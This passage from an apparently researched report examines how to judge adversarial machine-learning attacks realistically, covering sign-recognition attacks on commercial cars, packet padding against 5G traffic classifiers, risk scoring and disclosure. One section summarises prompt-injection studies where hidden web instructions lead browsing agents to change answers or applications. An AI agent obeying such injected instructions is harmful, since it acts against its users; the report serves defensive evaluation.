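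The error can also go the other way, because $e$ may be larger in operation. Kaya and colleagues found that their sandbox-trained model was less confident about traces that differed from its training data. It scored traces of the Emotet banking trojan at about 90% when they resembled its sandbox traces and about 60% when they were less similar. If the alarm threshold were 50% and an attacker could lower any score by 30 points, the detector would still catch the first group but miss the second. This example is hypothetical, since Kaya and colleagues did not test attacks, but it shows how a researcher who used only sandbox traces could conclude that the detector resists an attack that would work on real computers.

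An operator's response to false alarms can have a similar effect. If the operator raises the detection threshold to reduce them, the detector catches less malware, and more of the malware it still catches scores just above the threshold, where a small change is enough to evade detection.

The flow classifier from the 5G study has the same problem. An operator would train the classifier on its own traffic, which might make the baseline better than on the public captures, or worse if subscribers' habits change quickly. If the classifier already mistakes much web browsing for background traffic, a subscriber who pads her packets causes few additional errors. Researchers should therefore report $b$ and $e$ separately, along with the effect of random changes of the same size.

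### What to do without operational data

Researchers can run time-ordered tests on any dataset that has reliable dates and covers a long enough period. One split is too few, given the results for MalScan. Chow and colleagues recommend training on each period in turn, testing on the next, and reporting the mean and standard deviation of the area under time. On the harder dataset, this gives 0.72 ± 0.06 for DREBIN and 0.56 ± 0.16 for MalScan. A five-day recording such as CICIDS2017 is too short to show how a model's performance changes over months.

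An evaluator can also train a model on data from one source and test it on data from another. In a separate experiment, Chow and colleagues trained DREBIN on apps from Google Play. Its F1 score was 0.776 on other apps from Google Play and 0.265 on apps from other markets. They advise reporting results for each market separately, as a best and a worst case, because a mixed test set gives a figure between the two. Arp and colleagues similarly suggest building several estimates of the true distribution and analysing each separately.

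In the malware study, the detector trained in the American sandbox caught 92.6% of malware there but only 17.6% in the Chinese one, a clear warning that it would fail elsewhere. The detector trained in the Chinese sandbox still caught 60.7% in the American one, but only 11.2% on real computers. Both detectors caught less on real computers than in either sandbox, so performance in operation can be worse than the worst result across public sources.

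A second source of data also helps in choosing between versions of a model. When Kaya and colleagues chose versions by their results in the sandbox not used for training, detection on real computers rose from 11.2% to 13.9% for models trained on data from the Chinese sandbox, and from 7.5% to 14.2% for those trained on data from the American one. The method didn't help in every case, and the gains are small in absolute terms, but it needs no data from real computers.

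If the target system filters its input before it reaches the model, the researcher should apply similar filters to her test data. For malware, she could remove samples that public signatures already detect. She could also use public threat reports to estimate which families are currently common and weight her test set accordingly.

Reweighting to a plausible prevalence requires only the formula for precision. Since nobody outside knows the true prevalence, she should try several values. The estimates that Kan and colleagues collected for Android malware range from about 6% to 16.3%. At a true-positive rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 1%, precision would be between 86% and 95%, so the uncertainty hardly matters. For network flows, it matters much more:

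| Malicious flows | Precision |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 49% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.09% |

This calculation assumes that both rates carry over from the laboratory. Where she doubts the true-positive rate, she can replace it with its highest possible value, 100%, and obtain an upper bound:

$$\text{precision} \le \frac{\pi}{\pi + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

In the example of 10 million flows, even a detector that caught every attack would need a false-positive rate below 1% for its precision to exceed 0.1%. The bound is useful because, of the two rates, it depends only on the false-positive rate, which an operator can estimate fairly easily from the number of alarms on an ordinary day, when almost all traffic is harmless.

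Researchers can also test a behavioural malware detector on real data without seeing the data. Kaya and colleagues cannot share their traces from real computers, but they invite other researchers to send them a trained detector. They run it on the traces and return a detailed report. An operator could offer the same service for its own traffic.

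## When a model's error becomes a system's failure

Fooling a model does not always change what the product that uses it does. Other inputs can outweigh the model's answer, as when Gmail's filename rules sent a file to the right scanner regardless of Magika's answer. The product may also remember earlier answers, apply fixed rules, or leave the decision to a person. An attack succeeds at the system level if it changes what the whole product does. This can happen even without a model error, as when phones reported false positions to get more transmission power.

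Most researchers test the model but not the system that uses it. *On the Semantic AI Security in Autonomous Driving* (2022), a survey of attacks and defences for self-driving cars, found that 74.6% of the works it reviewed tested only a component. It also cites evidence that an attack can fool an object detector up to 98% of the time and still not affect how the car tracks objects.

### Four cars and three published attacks

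Many new cars use a camera behind the windscreen to read road signs and display them to the driver. An attacker can put stickers on a sign so that the car doesn't detect it (a hiding attack) or put up a poster that the car mistakes for a sign (an appearing attack). In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested hiding attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024, which they borrowed or rented and anonymised as C1 to C4. Of the two signs in the test, C1 recognises only the stop sign, C3 and C4 only the 25 mph speed limit sign, and C2 both.

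The team chose three attacks, RP2, SIB and FTE, because the original papers had shown that they transfer between models. Nobody had released the code, so the team rebuilt the attacks with advice from the researchers who designed them. They built each attack on two surrogates, the object detectors YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN. With five pairs of car and sign, this made 30 combinations, and the team drove past each altered sign three times. An attack succeeded if the car did not display the sign when the driver needed it. The driver needs to see a stop sign displayed before the car reaches it, and a speed limit as the car passes the sign, because the cars only display a new limit then.

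| Attack | Transfer success in original paper | C2 stop sign, YOLO v5 surrogate | C2 stop sign, Faster R-CNN surrogate | All other cars and signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 18.9% | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 24 |
| SIB | 46.1% | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 24 |
| FTE | 89.8% | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 24 |

The cars recognised unaltered signs every time. Overall, the attacks succeeded in 6.67% of runs, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers, so tests on stand-ins had greatly exaggerated the danger to most of these cars. But they had understated the danger to C2. RP2, the weakest attack in the published results, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs when the team built it on Faster R-CNN, though in none when they built it on YOLO v5. FTE had the strongest published results and had reportedly worked on an unnamed commercial car, but it failed on all four of these cars. A manufacturer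 that relied on the published figures would therefore have worried about FTE rather than RP2.

### How the cars remember signs

Wang and colleagues noticed that C2 kept displaying a stop sign until the car had passed it. To find out whether the car was still detecting the sign or had stored it, they parked each car, showed it an unaltered sign for one or three seconds, and hid the sign for 20, 40 or 60 seconds. They then drove past the place where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 behaved in every run as if the sign were still there, while C1 never did. Ordinary object tracking typically drops an object within three seconds, so the team concluded that the three cars store a sign with its location and delete it only after passing that location, a behaviour they call spatial memorisation.

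If a car stores the signs it detects, an attacker who wants to hide a sign has to succeed at every moment when the car could detect it, while an attacker who wants to make a false sign appear has to succeed only once.

Wang and colleagues suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks did so poorly. But C1 resisted every attack on it without such memory, and C2, the only car that any attack fooled, had it, so memory can't be the whole explanation. The cars' models may differ from the surrogates, but nobody outside the companies can check this.

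### Measuring success over a whole approach

Researchers had usually measured these attacks by the average share of video frames in which they worked. Wang and colleagues propose measures that take memory into account. Let $d$ be the distance from which the car can detect the sign, $v$ its speed, and $t$ the time it needs to store a sign. The approach then contains

$$m = \frac{d}{vt}$$

moments at which the car could store it. The researcher divides the distance into $n$ equal stretches and measures the attack's success rate $f_i$ in each. The system-level success rates for hiding a sign and for making one appear are

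$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i^{\,m/n} \qquad\qquad \text{SysAA} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1-f_i)^{m/n}$$

The exponent $m/n$ is the number of moments in each stretch.

Suppose there are ten moments and the attack's success at each is independent of the others. A hiding attack that works 90% of the time at each moment succeeds in $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, of approaches. An appearing attack that works 10% of the time at each moment succeeds in $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%. The old measure would have rated these attacks at 90% and 10%, respectively.

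Moments in a real approach are not independent, because the stickers and the light stay the same throughout. If all ten moments always succeeded or failed together, the system-level rates would be 90% and 10%, the same as under the old measure. The real rates probably fall between these and the rates calculated by assuming independence.

Wang and colleagues also prove that, at equal model-level rates, hiding a sign is never easier than making one appear. This requires at least one full moment. With half a moment and a rate of 50%, the formulas give 71% for hiding a sign and 29% for making one appear. This exception would matter only if a car passed very quickly.

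### Earlier claims under the new measures

The team printed attacked stop signs, filmed them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and tested them on public detectors. Nobody knows the exact value of $t$ for a commercial car, but one second was enough in the memory test. The team therefore averaged the results over values of $t$ from 0.05 to 1 second, and over speeds of 25, 30 and 35 mph.

| Hiding attack | Known model, per frame | Known model, system level | Six other models, per frame | Six other models, system level |
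|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

By these figures, RP2 and FTE would rarely hide a stop sign from a car with memory, even if the attacker knew the model.

SIB proposed a hiding attack and an appearing attack, and their ranking also reversed at system level. On a known model, the hiding attack was about three times as successful as the appearing attack per frame, but at system level the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On other models the system-level gap was wider, with the appearing attack at 64.2% and the hiding attack at 12.4%.

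The same paper had also recommended nesting a small pattern for short distances inside a larger one for long distances. This raised the per-frame success of an appearing attack from under 70% to over 80%. At system level, the simpler design already succeeded 98.2% of the time, so nesting gained less than two points.

The averages don't show how much the result depends on $t$. With RP2's measured rates and a speed of 30 mph, the formula gives 15% if the car needs one second to store a sign and 2% if it needs half a second.

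RP2's per-frame average was also too high. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study with the same first author, reports the same measurements and also how the detector handled unaltered signs. The detector missed every unaltered sign beyond 20 metres, but the average counts this range as nearly 100% success for the attacker. Within 20 metres, RP2's average was 35%. SysHA avoids this mistake because a stretch with 100% success multiplies the result by one. Part of the fall from 56.8% to 6.6% therefore comes from correcting the inflated baseline and is unrelated to memory.

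### Limits of the car tests

For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure, which by their own formula makes hiding a sign much harder. A sign visible from 50 metres stays in view for 22 seconds at 5 mph but less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. If a car needs one second to store a sign, and an attack has an independent 90% chance of working at each moment, it succeeds in 9% of approaches at 5 mph and 68% at 30 mph. The attacks may therefore be more dangerous on real roads than in the tests. The slow speed also makes the result for C2 more worrying, because RP2 and SIB must have worked at almost every moment of each approach to succeed three times in a row.

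Three runs is also a small sample. An attack that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs in about a third of such tests. Wang, Xie and colleagues think more runs would probably not have changed the results, and explain that 30 runs per sign would have taken at least ten hours, during which the light would have changed. They tested only on sunny afternoons, so the results provide little evidence about how the attacks would perform at night or in rain.

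The team reproduced the attacks, and not all of the reproductions matched the originals. Its version of SIB succeeded 84.5% of the time on the original surrogate, compared with 60.5% in the original paper. An attack could also fail on a commercial car because the team got some detail wrong.

The paper estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. That figure counts every car sold by five brands, but the team tested one model from each of four brands, so it is better read as the five brands' market share than as a minimum.

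### When the car has to brake

When a car brakes by itself instead of just showing the sign to the driver, timing also matters. Wang, Luo and colleagues simulated a car that detects stop signs, tracks them, plans its route and controls its speed. They measured how often detectors missed printed signs altered by the attacks outdoors, and removed the same share of detections in the simulator. The attacks had average success rates between 5.2% and 71.2%, but none made the car run a stop sign in ten runs at each of three speeds. The car always began tracking the sign before reaching its minimum braking distance. At 30 mph, for example, that distance is about 15 metres, and one detector still recognised SIB's sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres.

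The earlier zeros came from attacks whose designers had considered only the detector, so they did not show that the car was safe. The team then redesigned the attacks to concentrate on the distances where a missed sign matters, and the violation rate rose by about 70 percentage points on average. At 35 mph, the improved FTE attack made the car run the stop sign every time.

The settings of the rest of the system also changed how often the same attack on the same model succeeded. At 35 mph with gentle braking, the original FTE attack succeeded in 20% of runs with the tracking settings of the driving system Apollo and in 50% with those of Autoware, another driving system. With hard braking, it never succeeded with either.

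Appearing attacks also have timing problems. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to make posters that a detector mistakes for signs. On two commercial cars, the posters made false signs appear in 97% of runs, which fits the prediction that appearing attacks are easier. In a simulated driving system, a poster for a false stop sign made the car stop in all ten runs. SIB's appearing attack never stopped the car, because the detector recognised it only at close range, too late to affect the car's driving. Yet the same attack scores 87.6% on SysAA against a known model. Both results can hold because a single late detection can put a sign on the dashboard without stopping the car. A researcher therefore has to state which outcome she counts as system-level success.

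Human checks and fixed rules can stop some attacks and not others. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Runtime Stealthy Perception Attacks against DNN-based Adaptive Cruise Control Systems*, altered camera images so that a cruise control system misjudged the distance to the vehicle ahead. In simulation without safeguards, their attack always caused a hazard, and an older gradient-based method did so about half the time. When they added a simulated driver, automatic emergency braking and limits on acceleration, their attack still succeeded 82.6% of the time, but the older method never did. Comparing the attacks on the model alone would have missed most of that difference. The simulated driver noticed every anomaly almost instantly and reacted 2.5 seconds later, so real drivers would probably prevent fewer accidents.

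### Web agents that start but do not finish

System-level tests have also changed the assessment of AI agents that browse the web. In *WASP*, Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) hid instructions for agents in web content. The attacks partly succeeded in up to 86% of cases, but the agents often failed to complete what the attacker wanted, which the paper calls "security by incompetence". Similarly, in *ANGLER* (2026), agents engaged with malicious pop-ups in 52.4% of cases, but the attacker achieved her goal in only 17.1%.

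To see what caused such a gap, a researcher needs to record how far each attack got. *MUZZLE* (2026) counts an attack as a partial success if the agent adopts the attacker's goal but doesn't complete it, because the model abandons the goal or something in the environment stops the agent. If the model abandoned the goal, a more persistent instruction might work. If the website required a password that the agent didn't have, the attacker would need another way to reach the goal.

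*BrowseSafe++* (2026) separates attacks that only change the agent's answer from attacks that change something in an application. The attacker could revise her instructions up to 64 times per task:

| Model | Original instructions, all goals | Revised, changes the answer | Revised, changes the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
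| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 86.0% | 59.5% |
| Kimi K2 | 0.6% | 97.0% | 91.4% |

GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5 look about equally vulnerable when judged by their answers. But attackers changed an application twice as often with Haiku 4.5, which matters more to someone whose agent can send money. With Kimi K2, an attack that could change the answer could nearly always change the application too, so the model's incompetence gave little protection. The first column shows the same danger as the stop-sign simulations, because a researcher who tried only the original instructions would have found all four models nearly immune.

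### Estimating success when the mechanism is unknown

An outsider often can't see what lies between a model and the product's behaviour, but she can list the plausible mechanisms and calculate how often an attack would succeed under each. She should start by defining the harmful outcome and then work backwards to the model's answer, noting every point where other data, stored answers, a rule or a person could affect the result. Manuals, technical standards and open-source products of the same kind are good places to look for these mechanisms.

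For the 5G flow classifier, the harmful outcome might be that the network moves an active subscriber to a slower slice. Suppose that padding makes the classifier label 60% of her browsing flows as passive, and that without padding it mislabels 10%. The figures are invented, and the calculation assumes that the errors are independent:

| How the slicing function might use the labels | Moved to slower slice, with padding | Without padding |
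|---|---|---|
| It follows the latest label | 60% | 10% |
| It follows the majority of the last five | 68% | 1% |
| It moves her only if all of the last five are passive | 8% | Almost 0% |
| It moves her if any of the last five is passive | 99% | 41% |
| The subscriber's contract overrides the label | 0% | 0% |

The column without padding helps eliminate candidate rules. Few operators would accept a rule that slowed down 41% of active subscribers on an ordinary day, so the researcher can drop it. The other rules give a spread from 0% to 68%. She should report the whole spread and the rule behind each figure, because an average would not describe any of these systems.

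She should then repeat the calculation assuming that all five flows succeed or fail together. Under that assumption, every rule that uses the labels gives 60% with padding. The true figure may be closer to this, because the phone pads all its flows in the same way. If she still has the sequence of labels from her experiment, she can apply each rule to it directly and avoid the assumption.

The attacker may also adapt to the mechanism. *A Taxonomy of System-Level Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) distinguishes attacks that aim for a particular vehicle failure from those that cause arbitrary errors and leave the consequences to chance. Aimed attacks are more effective but require knowledge of the system that attackers often lack. The researcher could therefore calculate the spread both for an attacker who pads at random and for one who knows the rule and, for example,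 saves her padding for five flows in a row.

If the product is on sale, an assessor can narrow the range of estimates with harmless tests. Wang, Xie and colleagues discovered the memory in three of their cars using an ordinary road sign and a short, timed wait, without an attack or access to the software.

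## Reporting results that an operator can apply

An operator that reads about a successful attack on a stand-in has to decide whether its own system is at risk. It knows that system far better than the researcher does, so it can settle much of the question itself if she states which conditions have to hold. For the padding attack on the 5G flow classifier, there are five:

| Condition | How the operator can check it |
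|---|---|
| The classifier uses features that padding changes, such as packet and byte counts | Read the list of features |
| It learns from subscribers' recent traffic (for poisoning only) | Read the retraining procedure |
| The padding shows up in the flow record | Send padded and unpadded traffic from a test phone and compare the records |
| Padded traffic still does its job | See whether web pages load on the test phone |
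| A wrong label changes the phone's slice | Reverse the label in a test network and watch the slice |

The operator should start with the conditions it can check without running a test. If the classifier uses none of the affected features, the result does not apply, and the operator does not need to set up a test phone.

In *Risk Management Framework for Machine Learning Security*, Breier, Baldwin and colleagues (2020) suggest more general questions, such as where a deployed model gets its input, whether its outputs stay confidential and whether anything validates them. These questions help an operator find weak points, but a researcher still has to state the conditions for her own attack, because only she knows what it depends on.

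### The form of a claim

A claim that an operator can use fits into two sentences:

> On [data], an attacker with [knowledge and means] who makes [this change, at this intensity] changes the [metric] of [model] from [before] to [after, with an interval]. We expect a similar effect in systems where [conditions] hold.

Here is the claim for the attack on the flow classifier at the time of use, with details from the paper by Apruzzese and colleagues:

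| Part | Slicing by network flow |
|---|---|
| Data | Harmless traffic from eight CTU-13 captures, recorded on a university campus; more than 95% of flows are background |
| Model | One random forest per capture, using 13 fields of flow records from the Argus export tool |
| Attacker | A subscriber with six devices who knows some of the features and sees no output |
| Change | 0 to 300 random bytes added to each packet those devices send |
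| Before | Accuracy 0.99, F1 0.81 on active connections |
| After | Much worse for three devices, slightly worse for three |
| Conditions | The ones above, except retraining |

The "after" row has no numbers because the paper shows these results only in a bar chart. The chart also doesn't separate them by the amount of padding, so an operator cannot tell whether the attacker needs 20 bytes or 300.

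The paper is also unclear about what share of the internal hosts the six devices make up. It gives about 5%, but its appendix mentions almost 300 hosts, which would make the share 2%. The difference hardly matters for evasion, but it does for poisoning, because an operator with a million subscribers needs to know how many phones an attacker would have to control. The team also picked the eight captures because the six devices were busy in them, so the devices' share of the traffic may be higher than their share of the hosts.

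None of these gaps makes the experiment wrong, and the team could probably fill them from its records.

### Releasing an attack that others can run

An operator learns most by running the attack on its own traffic. The malware researchers Kaya and colleagues have traces they cannot share, so they offer to run other people's detectors on those traces. A researcher who lacks an operator's data can make the opposite offer and send the operator her attack to run.

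For the flow classifier, the researcher would release a script that takes a packet capture and a list of test devices, pads the packets those devices sent, and writes a new capture. The operator would run its own export tool and classifier on both captures and compare the labels. The operator could keep all its data and tell her only the scores.

The script has to work on packets, because an operator whose system uses different features can't use a script that edits the researcher's feature table. It should let the operator set the maximum packet length, and it should report how many packets it discarded as inconsistent. With a small public capture and its expected output, the operator could check that the script runs correctly. Many operators keep flow records but not packets, so they may have to record some traffic from test phones first.

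The researcher should also release her random seeds, the numbers that determine every random choice a program makes. With the same seeds and software, others should get nearly the same result. If she used several seeds, she should report how much the results varied. Apruzzese and colleagues did this in their test on radio signals, where they repeated each attack 20 times on randomly chosen measurements.

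Failed attacks belong in the release too. Suppose a researcher tries 20 useless attacks, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to work. The chance that at least one appears to work is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. If she publishes only that one, nobody can tell that it was a fluke. Failures can also show an operator what protects a system. For example, the 5G team's failed attack on DeepSlice showed that the slice did not depend on the time of day.

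Results should cover a range of intensities, because a larger change does not always do more harm, as the channel-quality test showed. Reporting a range also lets operators apply their own limits. For example, an operator that would notice phones sending 30% more data than usual can look up how much damage an attacker could do below that level.

An average over several attacks can hide how well the strongest one works. Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness for leading image classifiers. The worst case is usually more relevant because an attacker who can choose among attacks will use the strongest, though an attacker who gets no feedback may not know which one that is.

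There is little evidence on how operators read such reports. Talluri found no user studies on this in the nine sources he analysed, a very small sample of the field. A researcher could show a draft to one or two operators and ask what they would do next.

### How certain a success rate is

In the car tests, each altered sign got three drives. An attack that failed all three times has an observed success rate of 0%, but its true rate could be much higher. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. For zero successes in $n$ independent runs, the exact two-sided interval starts at 0, and its upper end $p$ satisfies

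$$(1-p)^n = 0.025$$

With $n = 3$, $p$ is 0.71. In other words, an attack that works 71% of the time would still fail three times in a row in 2.5% of such tests. The same method gives these intervals:

| Result | Successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One attack that always failed on one sign | 0 of 3 | 0% to 71% |
| One attack that always worked on one sign | 3 of 3 | 29% to 100% |
| All combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign | 2 of 30 | 1% to 22% |
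| Cars that at least one attack fooled | 1 of 4 | 1% to 81% |
| A hypothetical longer test without a success | 0 of 72 | 0% to 5% |

Even a difference between always failing and always working can be weaker evidence than it looks. The RP2 attack hid the stop sign from one car in all three drives with one surrogate and in none of three with the other. If the choice of surrogate made no difference, three successes in six drives would all fall on the same surrogate 10% of the time by chance.

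The interval for 2 of 30 assumes that the combinations were independent, but they were not. Six of them involve the same sign and car, with the same camera and software. If that car recognises signs unusually well, the attacks are likely to fail in all six. Ten combinations share an attack, so a mistake the team made in rebuilding it would affect all ten. Both successes were on the same sign and car.

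A common approximation shows how much information such a test loses. If $n$ results come in groups of $m$, and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, they are worth about as much as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. The 30 combinations form five groups of six, one for each pair of car and sign. With a correlation of 0.5, they are worth fewer than nine independent tests, and with a correlation of 1 only five. The approximation ignores the shared attacks, so the true figure may be lower still. Counting all 90 drives separately would make the interval narrower, about 2% to 14%, but less honest, because the three drives in each combination always had the same outcome.

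The right calculation depends on the question. The owner of one of the four cars needs to know how reliably an attack works on that car, which more drives would show. A regulator who wants to know what share of car models is vulnerable needs tests on more models. With one vulnerable car out of four, the estimated share ranges from 1% to 81%. That range assumes a random sample of models, but the team used cars it could borrow or rent.

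NIST makes a similar distinction for language models in AI 800-3, a report from February 2026. Benchmark accuracy describes how well a model does on a fixed set of questions, and generalised accuracy how well it would do on similar questions outside that set. To estimate the latter, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), who wrote the report, use a generalised linear mixed model, which separates the sources of variation. For the cars, a simple version would be

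$$\log\frac{p_{ac}}{1-p_{ac}} = \mu + u_a + v_c$$

where $p_{ac}$ is the success rate of attack $a$ on car $c$, $\mu$ is the overall level, $u_a$ is the effect of the attack and $v_c$ the effect of the car. The method needs enough cars to estimate how much cars differ, and four are too few. With a sample that small, the researcher does better to print the results for each car and make no claim about cars in general.

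### Grades of evidence

An interval describes chance variation within an experiment, but not how close the experiment came to a real system. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of ways to protect images from unwanted AI processing, uses three grades for that closeness: laboratory tests on the researchers' own models, external tests on systems the researchers do not control, and sustained operational use.

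The grades were designed for protective changes to images, but they suit attacks fairly well. The 5G experiments are laboratory evidence, and the car tests are external evidence. An attack would have operational evidence if real attackers used it, as they did the old tricks found in the phishing pages that a security company's detector could not classify.

A higher grade can rest on weaker evidence. Three drives past a sign in a real car count as external evidence, while thousands of runs on a public model count only as laboratory evidence. The grade also depends on who controls the system, which may not match how realistic the test is. For example, the Gmail test reached a production service, but the researchers worked for the company that runs it. A report should therefore give the grade, the number of independent tests and the interval separately.

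Zhang and colleagues do not apply the grades consistently themselves. In their table of methods that hide faces from recognition software, the column for this axis mostly lists where the protection runs, such as on the user's device before upload, not how strong the evidence is.

### Turning results into a risk score

An operator with many ML systems also has to decide which attack to worry about first. *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025) proposes a method for people who know their system but not adversarial ML. The owner answers a questionnaire about the system, one particular attacker and the damage that different failures would cause. For each attack on a fixed list, FRAME multiplies scores for what the attacker needs, such as access to training data, and rescales the product to get the attack's feasibility. It takes the attack's success rate from a dataset of published attacks.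 If no record matches the system, it uses less similar records and gives them lower weights.

For an attack that is possible only digitally or only physically, the score is

$$S = 10 \times \text{feasibility} \times \text{success rate} \times \text{impact}$$

with a maximum of 10. FRAME sets the score to zero if the attack requires feedback that the attacker cannot get. For the subscriber who pads her traffic, this would rule out every attack that relies on the classifier's output.

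The score is only as reliable as the published success rates. An attack on road signs with a feasibility of 0.5 and an impact of 0.8 would score 2.1 using 51.6%, the average success rate in the original papers on the three attacks in the car tests. It would score 0.3 using 6.67%, the rate on the four real cars. Shapira and colleagues used a language model to extract the rates from papers, and when they checked 50 records by hand, the average accuracy score was 0.8. A paper that states its results clearly is easier for people and software to read correctly.

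The FRAME paper has two mathematical problems. It says the impact score rises with the severity of the damage, but the printed formula multiplies terms of the form "one minus severity", so the score falls as severity rises. Subtracting that product from one would fix this. The second problem is that FRAME overstates the benefit of defences. In an example about product reviews, adversarial retraining reduces an attack's success rate to 30%, and FRAME multiplies the old score of 5.984 by 0.3 to get 1.795. But the old score already includes the success rate without the defence. If that rate had been 60%, retraining would have halved it, and the new score should be 2.992.

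Shapira and colleagues tried FRAME on six real systems, including one that steers traffic in an Open RAN network. The systems' developers said whether they agreed with the five attacks it ranked highest, and three experts gave the rankings an average of 9 out of 10 for overall accuracy. Both groups saw the rankings before judging them, which makes agreement more likely. Nobody ran the attacks. FRAME can help an operator choose what to test first, but its scores are not measured probabilities.

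### Data cards for private data

An outsider or a second operator may want to know how private traffic compares with the public data to judge whether a result applies. A data card, a short description of a dataset, could help. SPATA, the method by Vitorino and colleagues, produces a coded copy of every record by replacing values with bin numbers. The researchers suggest that outsiders could test a model's robustness on this copy without seeing the original.

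Their own results call for caution. They trained the same kinds of model on original and coded data, attacked both, and compared the macro F1, which is the average F1 over all classes:

| Dataset and model | Under attack, original data | Under attack, coded data |
|---|---|---|
| CICIDS, neural network | 53.7% | 74.1% |
| CICIDS, XGBoost | 34.0% | 30.9% |
| IoT-23, neural network | 34.0% | 26.7% |
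| IoT-23, XGBoost | 36.1% | 45.7% |

An outsider who had only the coded CICIDS data would have thought the neural network far more robust than it was. With IoT-23, a dataset of attacks on connected devices, the outsider would have underestimated its robustness. Vitorino and colleagues suggest that randomness in the attacks may explain some of the differences, but they give only one score per setting, so readers cannot check this. Some features also changed in importance, and the third most important feature for one CICIDS model fell by 16 places.

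The SPATA paper also did not test whether someone could recover private information from the codes. With eight levels of bins, a code can be very specific, and an unusual record may have a combination of codes that no other record shares. An operator that wants to help researchers could start with a simpler card that lists the export tool, the recording dates, the share of each class, and the median and spread of each feature. This card would not support an attack, but it would show differences in scale, which SPATA's codes hide.

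### What official documents ask for

No official document yet gives researchers a complete template for this kind of report. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, AI 100-2, is the most useful for wording. Its current edition dates from March 2025, with correction notes from that April and June. NIST intends it as a common language for later standards and practice guides, so researchers can use its terms for attack types and attacker knowledge. It does not specify how many runs an experiment needs.

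NIST's newer guidance on evaluation is mostly about language models or still in draft. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* asked for comments on the draft of AI 800-2 until 31 March 2026. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), another draft, AI 200-2, describes a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. Its comment period ended on 6 October 2026. In the call for comments, NIST (2026) also invited responses from people who use evaluation reports, such as business decision-makers, and operators are among those it should hear from.

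International guidance has the same gap. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that excludes adversarial testing and the interpretation of results, the two parts of a report on an attack.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, maintained by the US non-profit MITRE. It imposes no requirements. Citing ATLAS's identifier for a technique helps operators connect a researcher's result with their other security records. The catalogue also labels its case studies as real incidents or exercises, and research reports should make the same distinction. Because the catalogue changes often, a report should state which version it uses. Talluri, for example, cites version 5.3.0, which added cases about AI agents.

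Article 15 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these texts that creates legal duties. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and it lists data poisoning and adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must address where appropriate. It sets no maximum success rate for attacks. Article 13 is closer to the form of claim above because it requires the instructions for a high-risk system to include the level of robustness and cybersecurity that the provider tested, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect that level.

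These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the act itself lists as high-risk, such as safety components of critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

Many of the systems that researchers study with public data may not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The act's recitals exclude components used only for cybersecurity from the safety components of critical infrastructure, and this exclusion probably covers intrusion detectors. A classifier that assigns network slices would count as high-risk only if safety depended on it.

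### Disclosing results to vendors

Researchers who find a flaw in a product usually report it privately to the vendor and agree on a date for publication, often about 90 days later. A result from a stand-in fits this procedure badly, because the researcher has not shown that any product has the flaw. What she should do depends on how close the stand-in is to a product:

- If it is a published part of a product, as Magika is of Gmail, she can tell the owner which part she attacked and ask for permission to test the rest.
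- If the product is on sale, she can try the attack on her own copy and report what happened, including any failures.
- If it represents a type of system that many companies may use, as in the 5G study, no single vendor is responsible. She can contact an industry body. The GSMA, the association of mobile operators, runs a disclosure programme for flaws that affect the industry as a whole.

Very general warnings are of little use. In 2020, the CERT Coordination Center, which handles reports of software flaws, published a note that classifiers trained by gradient descent are vulnerable to adversarial examples. The note was correct, but it applied to nearly every neural network, so operators could not use it to decide which systems to check first. A private report should therefore include the claim, the conditions, the script and the evidence grade. It should also say plainly that the researcher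 has not tested the vendor's system, because a vendor that discovers this itself may dismiss the whole report.

Releasing the script for a simple attack, such as padding packets, gives attackers little they could not write themselves. If the attack took months to develop and probably affects a running service, the researcher should wait for the vendor to respond before releasing the script.

### What interviews can confirm

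Talking to operators is often the only contact a researcher has with the target system. An interview can establish facts that the operator can look up, such as whether a classifier exists, which features it uses and who labels its training data. The 5G team asked this kind of question about non-disclosure agreements.

An operator's view that an attack is feasible is weaker evidence, because the operator may mean that a phone can send padded packets, that the classifier would mislabel them, or that subscribers would lose service. Operators may also have reasons to play down a weakness, or to agree politely with a researcher who has just presented one.

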